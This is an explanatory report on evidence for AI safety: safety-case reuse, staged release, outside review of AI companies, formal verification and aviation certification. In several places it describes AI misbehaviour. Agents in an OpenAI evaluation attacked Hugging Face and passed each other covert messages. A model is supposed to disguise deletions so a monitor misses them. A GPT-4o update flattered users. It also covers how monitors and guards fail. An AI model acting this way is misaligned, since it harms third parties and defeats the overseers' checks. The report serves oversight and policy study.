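| Claim | New model | Fine-tuned version | Access to email | Use in a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts an unauthorised deletion in at most one task in 1,000 | Retest | Retest | Retest | Retest |
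| A monitor blocks at least 95% of attempts | Retest | Retest | Retest | Keep |
| The agent can't reach the backups | Retest | Keep | Retest | Keep |
| Staff can restore lost data within a day | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| The customer can safely wait a day | Keep | Keep | Keep | Reassess |

The safety case should also record the assumptions behind these entries. The company can keep the third claim after fine-tuning only if the original test brought out the model's full hacking ability and the fine-tuning doesn't add to it. It can keep the second and third claims in the hospital only if the hospital uses the same monitor and backup system.

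The third claim depends partly on how good the old model was at hacking, because the company tested the backups by letting that model try to break in. This dependency is easy to miss because the claim seems to concern only the backups. If the company had recorded only the backup system as a dependency, it would have kept the result after switching to a more capable model. The engineers who reused Ariane 4's guidance software made a similar mistake when they overlooked that it depended on the old rocket's trajectory.

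Relying on an outdated result for the second claim can greatly understate the risk. The original model attempted a deletion in at most one task in 1,000, and the monitor failed to block 5% of those attempts, so at most one task in 20,000 led to an unblocked deletion. Suppose the new model attempts deletions no more often but disguises them better, so the monitor blocks only 60%. The limit rises to one task in 2,500, eight times what a company would calculate if it reused the old result for the monitor.

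Software could keep such a case up to date. Whenever someone changes the model, its tools or its instructions, the software would mark the affected claims as unsupported, rerun the automatic tests, and restore the claims whose results were still within their limits. It could also suspend a claim after an incident in real use. People would still have to repeat some checks themselves, such as asking the hospital how long it can wait. The method fails if a claim depends on something nobody recorded, or if the new model creates a danger that none of the claims covers.

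### New abilities in similar models

Critics of reuse can object that we should expect such dangers, because a new ability can appear even when two models seem alike. For example, if an attack has 20 steps, and a model completes each step independently with probability p, it completes the whole attack with probability p²⁰.

| Success on one step | Success on all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
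| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that scores 99% on a test of single steps completes the whole attack more than twice as often as one that scores 95%, even though the two scores look similar. Real models can sometimes correct their mistakes, so the exact figures will differ. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's simulated network attack, and a developer that therefore expected GPT-6.2 Astra to fail it too would have been badly wrong.

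Supporters of reuse can reply that a developer can save time without keeping the old results. It can reuse the simulated network, the software that grades the attempts and the argument that connects the scores to a safety claim, then run the new model through the same tests. The 20 business days in the Code include designing, adapting, debugging and running an evaluation and analysing the results, so a developer with a working test can skip much of the preparation.

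Automatic tests, unlike drug trials, may take only hours or days to repeat, so carrying over old results saves little time and adds a risk. Carrying over results could save much more time for studies that need people, such as trials of how much a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. A developer could keep using the result of such a study for newer models until quicker tests show a relevant gain in ability, and then repeat the study.

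Test methods also become less useful as models improve, because a benchmark can't show which models are more capable once they solve nearly all of its tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Reusing a safety case also repeats its omissions, so a hazard missing from the first version will be missing from every copy until someone adds it.

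### Recognition between states

An AI model hosted in one country can serve users almost everywhere, so several governments may want to assess it. If they accepted each other's assessments, as aviation authorities do for much of their certification work, the model would need to be assessed only once. But each government would need to know enough about the others' assessments to trust them.

Secrecy makes it difficult to carry safety evidence over from one model to the next. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. A government that read only the public version would have to take METR's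 word for much of the reasoning. Even the full evidence might not be conclusive, because METR reports that much of what was removed had several plausible interpretations.

Allied governments could exchange the full evidence under confidentiality agreements. The AI Office already receives developers' reports without redactions, except where national security laws require them. Rival governments are much less likely to share such evidence, and developers may object to more copies being made. Even among allies, recognition would remove an independent check, and governments might disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

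Governments could more easily recognise each other's test methods. If one published a test and its grading software, another could run it on the same model within days and reach its own decision. Some tests of dangerous knowledge are too sensitive to publish, so governments would have to share those only with trusted partners. Governments could also agree to tell each other when they refuse a model or learn of a serious incident. The FDA's doubts about DePuy's artificial hip stayed confidential while British surgeons kept implanting it, and an AI model can reach far more people than an implant.

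## Provisional release and outside review of AI models

If neither test scores nor an earlier model's record can show whether a new model is safe, its developer could release it provisionally and gather the missing evidence while people use it. The FDA allows this for drugs through accelerated approval, but it can also refuse a drug, require a later trial and take the drug off the market. American and European law does not require developers to get approval before releasing an AI model, and it is not obvious that an approval system would work for AI.

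### The conditions for an approval system

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. In medicine, the regulator can identify the product and the firm, tests can measure the main risks, and a firm can't easily hide the development or testing of new products. Frontier models meet some of these conditions better than others.

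Evidence about a frontier AI model is harder to pool than evidence about a medical product such as a hip implant, where every report describes the same object. Developers and customers keep modifying the model, so reports about it may describe versions with different tools and safeguards. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that the FDA's methods fit finished applications best, because an assessor can check whether a product is safe and effective for a particular use. For the underlying models, it suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

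Only a few well-known companies train frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell thought rising costs might keep the number small, but that cheaper training methods could let many smaller organisations build or alter capable models. Companies that deploy models often know too little about them to test them properly.

The risks of a frontier model are harder to measure than those of a drug. Drug reviewers know most of the ways in which a drug can injure people, and many injuries happen often enough in trials to count. Nobody can list all the ways in which a frontier model could cause harm, let alone give each a probability. Red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour, mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of American financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

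AI testing is also less visible than drug testing. A drug company must register a molecule with the FDA before trying it on people, and outside doctors and statisticians usually take part in the trial. An AI company can test a model in private and publish only some of the results. Even drug companies often fail to complete the studies they promised once their product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

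A company can profit from a secret AI model by using it in its own work, whereas a secret drug earns little because doctors won't prescribe it and insurers won't pay for it. A rule could require the owners of large data centres to report big training runs, but developers might move to countries without one. An unreleased model can also do harm, since thieves may copy it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a company's internal test.

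METR (2026) thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than assessments of one model at its public release, at least for misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet but could develop. The American drug law of 1906 let the government act only against drugs already on the market. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after several crises and advances in pharmacology and statistics. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that AI regulators may not be able to learn so gradually if one of the first crises is a catastrophe.

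### When provisional release is reasonable

Releasing a model on incomplete evidence is reasonable if the early harm is limited, use of the model produces the missing evidence, someone collects that evidence, and the release can be reversed. Whether a release meets these conditions depends largely on how people get access to the model. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests to it, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run a copy.

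| Premise | Access through the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Early harm is limited | The developer can start with a few known customers and restrict what they do | Anyone can download the model on the first day and remove its safeguards |
| Use produces the missing evidence | Yes, for harms that are common and visible | Yes, but the evidence comes from many altered versions |
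| Someone collects it | The developer can keep records of use | Nobody has complete records |
| The release can be reversed | The developer can switch the model off | Copies remain in circulation |

With access through servers, a developer can let use grow in stages. Suppose that each stage has k times as many tasks as the one before. After n tasks without a serious incident, the rule of three puts the rate of incidents below about 3/n. The next stage has kn tasks, so the expected number of incidents is at most about

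kn × 3/n = 3k

The limit depends only on how fast use grows. The next stage could bring up to 30 incidents if each stage is ten times as large as the last, but only up to six if each is twice as large. Growing from 10,000 tasks to 100 million takes four tenfold steps or 14 doublings, so at one step a week, doubling takes about three months instead of one. The developer can reduce the harm further by stopping at the first incident, if it notices. But the calculation assumes that later customers resemble the early ones, and slowing the schedule is not enough protection when even one incident would be unacceptable.

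Public use can reveal problems that tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with bad ideas. OpenAI had no specific test for this before release, but users soon complained, and the company restored an earlier version within days. People who get a model's help with a crime have no reason to complain, so ordinary use is much less likely to reveal that kind of failure.

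A developer can have the records and still overlook a problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, says that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The company then raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Drug companies must now agree on the conditions of a confirmatory trial by the day of accelerated approval. An AI developer could similarly commit before release to what it will measure, by what date, and which results would end the release.

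Switching off a model on a server is technically easy, but the developer loses revenue, and customers may have built products that depend on it. If the developer alone decides whether to withdraw a model, it has a reason to wait for more evidence, as the makers of Avastin and Makena did.

Published model weights can't be recalled. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, watching for misuse before releasing each larger version. It could have withheld the largest version but not taken back the smaller ones already published. Publishing weights is therefore more like giving an irreversible gene therapy than selling a pill that can be withdrawn, so evidence of safety needs to come before release.

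A developer could offer a model through its servers for several months and publish the weights only if nothing serious happened. Those months would provide useful evidence, but only about the model running with filters and monitoring, which people who download the weights can leave out. So the developer would also have to test the model without these safeguards.

### People who did not accept the risk

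A patient with a fatal cancer who takes an unproven drug risks their own health for a chance of living longer. The break-even calculation for accelerated approval compares benefits and harms to patients who take the drug. With an AI model, the customers and the developer may receive most of the benefit while people who have not agreed to the risk suffer the harm. Examples are Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation, and the victim of a fraud committed with a new model.

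A regulator can still weigh the benefits against the harms, but it can't use the consent of those at risk to justify an uncertain release. One response is to limit provisional release to uses where the customer bears most of the risk. For example, a company could test a new coding agent on copies of its own files before the developer lets the agent act freely on the internet. This doesn't help with a model that could teach someone to make a weapon, because such a model endangers others from the first conversation.

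### Companies that assess themselves

Developers currently judge most of their models themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, sets out a safety argument in numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also has a section on limitations and a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment.

As in Boeing's delegated unit, employees judge their employer's product. But the FAA decides which findings to delegate, sets the standard and audits the unit. It can also take a task back, as it did with airworthiness certificates. An AI company largely writes its own safety standard and can change it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's complaint that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the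 company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

METR, which has no legal authority over the companies, provides some of the missing scrutiny. On 20 October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

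This is only partial reassurance, because an argument based on a model's limited abilities weakens with each more capable model. The reviewers also relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. The company had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

Two days later, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that a three-week exercise with deep access had found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though METR has not checked the fixes.

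Outside reviewers are also getting more direct access to evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential information, as it did from METR's November assessment of automated research.

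Amodei has compared such teams to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, disagrees, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the AI companies and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, as Carpenter and Ezell note, but there are thousands of banks and only a few frontier developers. The objection about authority is harder to answer than the one about staffing, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

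Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people will lose control of AI and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify. Researchers can develop such methods only if they can see the evidence, so redactions slow that research and weaken public scrutiny.

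### Comparing the company's findings with an outsider's

The FAA returned some inspections to Boeing after both had examined similar aircraft for eight months and reported similar results. AI companies and outside evaluators have also begun to report findings on the same questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from automated research, but found the evidence for it inadequate. Counting the reviews of October and November, METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict at least four times.

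These agreements are weak evidence that Anthropic can be trusted to judge alone. If two careless assessors each wrote "low" in 95% of their reports without looking at the evidence, they would agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). METR is not careless, but it is impossible to tell from a record of only low-risk cases whether the company would recognise a high risk. METR also started from Anthropic's own reports, while the FAA's inspectors examined aircraft themselves.

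Findings close to a threshold are more revealing. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic considered it plausible that the speed-up had exceeded two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said that the July models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic and METR had nearly the same numbers, and the public version sounded more confident than the private one.

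A better test of trust would compare the faults that a company and outside reviewers find, instead of their verdicts. Suppose a company finds 40 faults in its safeguards, outsiders working separately find 30, and 24 faults are on both lists. The company found 24 of the 30 faults that the outsiders found, or 80%. If it found the same share of all faults, the total is about 50. The two lists together contain 46 different faults, so about four remain undiscovered.

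With only 30 faults to compare, the company's true share could be between about 61% and 92%. The estimate is also too high if both teams tend to miss the same things, as when Boeing's workers and the FAA's inspectors both failed to notice that bolts were missing from the Alaska Airlines aircraft. Still, an authority could repeat the comparison, delegate the kinds of checks the company did well, and check for new kinds of danger itself. It would have to do some checks without warning, because a company that knows it is being compared will be unusually careful.

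### What the law requires

Four laws apply to large AI developers in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, or soon will.

| Law | Main requirements | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models that pose large-scale risks must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Withdrawal of a drug |
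| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers | Reports of a drug's side effects |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Reports of a drug's side effects |
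| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | The FAA's audits of Boeing's unit |

None of these laws makes a developer wait for approval or has a close equivalent of the confirmatory trial, in which a company must prove a specific prediction to keep its product on sale. The state laws mainly make companies publish their own rules, so an audit of whether a company followed them would not show whether the rules were strict enough.

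The EU has the strongest power to reverse a release, but it can't delete weights that people have already downloaded. Fines may have little effect on large companies. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. A federal law could also replace some state rules. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill by Anthropic that would have overridden much state law, and doubts that it would have been better than no bill.

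### The dispute over approval before release

Opponents of compulsory approval argue that it would delay useful products and protect companies large enough to afford it. The AI Now Institute quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who warn that licensing would cause technological stagnation and threaten American leadership.

Delay matters more for AI models than for drugs. A two-month review takes about 1.4% of the sales life of a drug sold for 12 years, but a third of the life of an AI model that its developer replaces after six months. People can still use the previous model during the review, so they lose only the improvement.

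Whether outside review is worth the delay depends on what it catches. Suppose that a review takes 30 days and stops one dangerous model in every 100. For each dangerous model stopped, users would wait a total of 3,000 days, or about eight years, for better models. That delay is easy to justify if it prevents an epidemic, but hard to justify if it prevents only some embarrassing mistakes. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often a regulator would find a danger that the developer had missed and how serious it would be, and nobody has good data on either.

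The worry about large firms is also well founded. The AI Now Institute, which is sympathetic to stronger regulation, accepts that the FDA's requirements reduce competition. A law can exempt small developers, as New York's does, but a small company with an efficient training method could still build a dangerous model. Governments could instead base the requirement on a model's abilities and pay for small companies' tests.

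Supporters reply that a regulator has the most power before a product reaches the market, because the company can't earn money from it until the regulator approves it. The AI Now Institute also notes that drug companies learned much of what they know about how their products work because they needed the evidence to get approval to sell them. A similar rule might push AI companies to develop the measurements that Cotra says are missing. But until those measurements exist, a regulator would have little basis for approving or rejecting a model, so Carpenter and Ezell see value in starting with lighter rules such as registration and incident reporting.

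Opponents add that developers may move to countries with weaker rules. In medicine, Europe once had weaker rules than the United States but later tightened them, so competition between governments doesn't always lower standards. But an AI model is harder to keep out than a drug, because people can reach a foreign server from almost anywhere.

A compromise would require approval only for irreversible steps, above all publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities. Developers could release other models through their servers in stages, under conditions agreed in advance. Most releases would then face little delay. This would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test, so an authority would also need the power to inspect how companies use and test models internally.

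## Formal proof and graded levels of evidence for AI systems

Staged release and outside review show how an AI model has behaved so far. A formal proof could cover every situation that engineers can describe, and a computer could recheck the proof after each update. Grading AI systems as aviation authorities grade software would also save time, because less evidence would be required where a failure would do less harm. Both methods depend on knowing what the system is supposed to do, which is difficult with a model that people use for almost anything.

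### Three things to prove

When a company calls an AI system "formally verified", it may have proved something about the ordinary code around the model, the code the model writes, or the model's own behaviour. Engineers have made much more progress in verifying the first two.

| Subject of the proof | Example | Size | What was proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that could surround a model | xv6, the teaching operating system | 6,657 lines of code, about 1.3 million lines of proof | The kernel does what its specification requires |
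| Code that a model writes | The security software by secunet's AI agents | About 78,000 lines, 49,280 proof obligations | Mostly that the code has no run-time errors |
| A model's behaviour | Networks for an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions (2017) | 300 neurons in each network | A few rules about the advice given to pilots |

The code around a model includes the operating system that isolates an agent and the program that checks its permissions. A proof could show that two agents on the same computer can't read each other's memory. However, the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation found a way to leave each other messages. A proof of isolation rules that out only if its specification covers every service the agents share.

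A proof about a model's behaviour has to deal with the network itself. In the collision-avoidance networks, each neuron adds up its inputs with different weights, then passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Suppose a tiny network of this kind has one input x, between 0 and 1, and two neurons whose outputs it adds:

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so a tool that tracks just these ranges can prove only that y is at most 2. The tool can prove the tighter bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is below ½, the first neuron outputs zero and y = 1 − 2x, which is at most 1. If x is ½ or more, the second neuron outputs zero and y = 2x − 1, which is also at most 1.

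Every neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who analysed the collision-avoidance networks, wrote a tool that could rule out most cases without examining them. They proved, for instance, that 42 of the 45 networks would never output "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations where another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

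Later tools can handle larger networks, but nobody has published a comparable proof about the general behavior of a frontier model. One reason is the size of these models. Another is that nobody knows how to define a harmful answer mathematically in a way that covers every question people might ask a chatbot. The collision-avoidance networks, by contrast, have five inputs, such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write down exactly which advice would be wrong.

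### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to get guarantees without understanding everything that happens inside a model. They called it "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a **safety specification**, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

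A refrigerator for vaccines makes a simple example. The vaccines must stay between 2 and 8 °C, and the target is 5 °C. An ordinary thermostat removes a tenth of any deviation from the target each minute. An AI model adjusts the cooling to save electricity, and a simple program limits its effect to 0.2 degrees a minute in either direction. If x is the deviation now and u is the model's adjustment, the world model is

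next x = 0.9x + u, with u between −0.2 and 0.2

The safety specification requires x to always stay between −3 and 3. If the refrigerator starts within two degrees of the target, the deviation after a minute is at most 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2 degrees. The same calculation applies to every later minute, so the temperature always stays between 3 and 7 °C.

The range from −2 to 2 is a certificate, a mathematical object that is easy to check even if it was hard to find. For more complicated systems, an AI model can search for the certificate, and a small trusted program can check it. The proof needs no assumption about the AI model's reasoning, because the limit on u holds even if the model tries to ruin the vaccines.

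But the proof assumes that the world model is right. Suppose somebody leaves the door open, which warms the refrigerator by another 0.2 degrees a minute. In the worst case, the temperature passes 8 °C after seven minutes and eventually approaches 9 °C. The proof contains no mistake, but it doesn't apply to a refrigerator with an open door.

### The eight steps of critical-systems engineering

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the guaranteed safe AI proposal with the way engineers develop critical systems such as autopilots. They divide that work into eight steps and find only three of them in the proposal.

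| Step | In the refrigerator example | In the proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | How the temperature changes, and who opens the door | Yes |
| 2. State the system requirements | Keep vaccines cold with less electricity | No |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | Ask what could go wrong, such as an open door or a broken sensor | No |
| 4. State the safety requirements | Stay between 2 and 8 °C, even after any single fault | Yes |
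| 5. Validate the requirements | Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard | No |
| 6. Specify how the system works | Limit the model's adjustments to 0.2 degrees a minute | No |
| 7. Verify the system | Prove that the design and the program meet the safety requirements | Yes |
| 8. Write the assurance case | Argue from all this evidence that the refrigerator is safe to use | No |

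Engineers repeat the first five steps until the results stop changing, because a safety measure, such as an alarm for the open door, can itself fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard steps 3, 5 and 8 as the most important, difficult and failure-prone, and the proposal omits all three. The record of aircraft accidents supports their view. They also describe verification in aviation as slow and expensive, so proof could save a lot of time at step 7, but it would prevent few accidents.

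They concede that the missing steps may be implicit. A supporter of the proposal could add that building a world model requires asking what might happen, which is part of hazard analysis. This is reasonable, but an engineer who has to finish a model will probably concentrate on what it needs to include, whereas a hazard analyst's job is to look for what it leaves out.

### ARIA's revised programme

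Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas since mid-2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's director, Nora Ammann, puts its budget at about £60 million in a profile for MATS, a research training programme. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could control safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would help build international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

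In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a plan to spend £18 million on a team that would train specialised AI models for this work, and moved the money to software tools. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway.

Ammann (2026) set out the new aims in May in the second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. Because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, the programme would instead try to make society more resilient. It is building an open-source toolkit that large groups of AI agents can use to write mathematical models, specifications and proofs, and will apply it first to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet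 connections on which power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend. The programme ends in late 2027.

This shifts much of the effort from proving that an AI system behaves safely to using AI to prove that other software is safe. A verified firewall could protect a power grid from a dangerous model, but it wouldn't help an authority decide whether to certify that model. The programme still includes some learned components, such as neural networks that control physical equipment.

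Some of the work described in the new thesis would help with the steps Bloomfield and Rushby found missing, although the thesis is not a reply to them. ARIA wants tools that help people work out what they require, including knowledge they have never written down, tools that search specifications for hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and monitors that compare a running system with its world model. In the refrigerator, such a monitor could detect after one minute that the temperature was 0.2 degrees higher than the model allowed, six minutes before the vaccines became too warm. Someone would still have to close the door, or a backup would have to cool the refrigerator faster.

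ARIA's work on passing a proof from one organisation to another may be the most useful part for certification. An authority needs good reason to believe that a company's proof is about the system it actually sells, but the company may not want to reveal the system's details. Ammann suggests adapting cryptographic methods that let someone check a claim without seeing the confidential information behind it.

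### Why DO-178C does not fit a neural network

Manufacturers want to use neural networks in aircraft, so aviation authorities already have to decide what evidence to accept for learned behaviour. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, explain why the usual software guidance does not fit neural networks.

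DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. A neural network that recognises runways does so using a large set of numbers, which a computer adjusted until the network gave the right answers on training images. No line of code is specific to runways, and no single number corresponds to a requirement.

Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. Every input to a neural network passes through all its neurons, so a single image can give 100% coverage. An engineer who tested the runway network on one sunny photograph could report full coverage without knowing whether it worked in fog.

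The European authority, EASA, therefore asks for "learning assurance". The manufacturer must show that its data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, test the network on data not used for training, and estimate how well the results will carry over to new inputs. It must also check that the network behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as on the training computer. EASA said it would at first accept learned components only for software levels C and D, and only if they stop learning before entering service.

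The FAA began with individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. A bad recommendation would have only a minor effect, so the software was level D. Collins described the network, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show that it met the regulations. Because the level was low, both sides could work out what evidence a neural network needs before lives depended on one.

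### The draft standard for machine learning

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been working on common guidance for machine learning since 2019. Their draft, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to serve the same purpose as DO-178C does for other software. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

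The draft adds a stage between the design of the aircraft system and the ordinary development of software and hardware. In this stage, engineers set requirements for the learned component, collect and check the data, and train and test the model. They then convert the model into software or hardware under the existing standards and check that the result performs as well as the trained model.

The first edition of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that don't change in service. It can't be used above level C, and it leaves out information security and human factors. A frontier model's training alone would exclude it, because developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of supplying known answers.

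The standard is also late. A first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE aimed to publish by the end of 2025, then by June 2026. The responsible committee's page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Guidance on how to apply the standard and a study of what reinforcement learning would require are due in June 2027.

The delay matters to EASA because it wants a standard to support the AI rules it is writing. It proposed general rules in November 2025, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September it had not yet published its response to the comments. A second proposal will adapt those rules to particular parts of aviation.

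The FAA is concerned that the draft pays too much attention to how a manufacturer develops a model and too little to the finished product. It wants measurements of the model, including its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. This is sensible because little is known about which of DO-178C's 71 objectives prevent accidents. Regulators could also require such measurements for a frontier model whose developer keeps its training methods secret, though they couldn't confirm that the data cover all valid inputs to a chatbot, because nobody could list them.

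### Grading a model with no fixed use

DO-178C saves time because engineers know that some software, such as the in-flight film player, can't crash the aircraft and so needs less evidence. The developer of a general-purpose AI model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to recommend films or to adjust a patient's medicines. If an authority graded models by the worst failure they could contribute to, almost every capable model would be at the highest level, and grading would save little time.

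Other schemes grade AI systems by different criteria. EASA (2026) defines four AI levels by the role people play. At level 0 the system processes information not linked to a decision, at level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it may act with little or no human intervention. In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, which called for stronger safeguards as models gained more dangerous abilities. The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk uses and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI ranks world models, specifications and verifiers by the strength of the guarantee they can support.

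| Scheme | What sets the level | Main weakness for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and ED-324 | The worst effect of a failure | The developer doesn't know all the uses |
| EASA's AI levels | How much people do or supervise | A model that only gives advice can still cause a disaster |
| Anthropic's AI Safety Levels | Dangerous abilities | A harmless ability can be dangerous in the wrong job |
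| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The use | One model can have thousands of uses |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The strength of the evidence | It doesn't determine how much evidence a use needs |

These schemes measure different things, so an authority could combine them. EASA's levels, for example, are based on who is supposed to catch a mistake, while the software level is based on how bad the result would be if nobody did. A level that depends on human supervision is reliable only if people notice problems in time. Boeing assumed they would with MCAS, and EASA warns that simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

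The most practical approach is to grade each use of a model instead of the model, much as the FAA judges software as part of a particular aircraft. EASA applies this idea to the AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. As under DO-178C, a company may not need to qualify a tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The same AI model could therefore need no qualification when it writes proofs for a trusted program to check, but extensive evidence when it advises a maintenance engineer.

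A strong check can also reduce the evidence needed for the model. For systems whose main component nobody fully understands, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard that stops unsafe actions, like the simple monitor Rushby suggested for flight software. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent make payments and will accept at most one wrong payment in ten million tasks. By the rule of three, testing the whole system would take 30 million tasks without a wrong payment. The bank could instead show that the agent attempts a wrong payment in at most one of every 1,000 tasks, and that the guard misses at most one of every 10,000 attempts. That would take about 3,000 tasks in which the agent attempts no wrong payment, and 30,000 attempts that the guard blocks. If the guard enforces a simple rule, such as a list of approved recipients, engineers could prove that it works and skip most of those tests.

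The calculation assumes that the attempts in the test resemble those the agent would make. An agent that looks for payments the guard will accept could get far more than one in 10,000 past it. Guards also work best when a simple program can recognise a dangerous action, and no simple program can tell whether medical advice is wrong or whether a chemistry question comes from a student or a terrorist. For deliberate misuse, a grade based on the model's abilities is more useful, because a criminal chooses how to use the model and won't install a guard.

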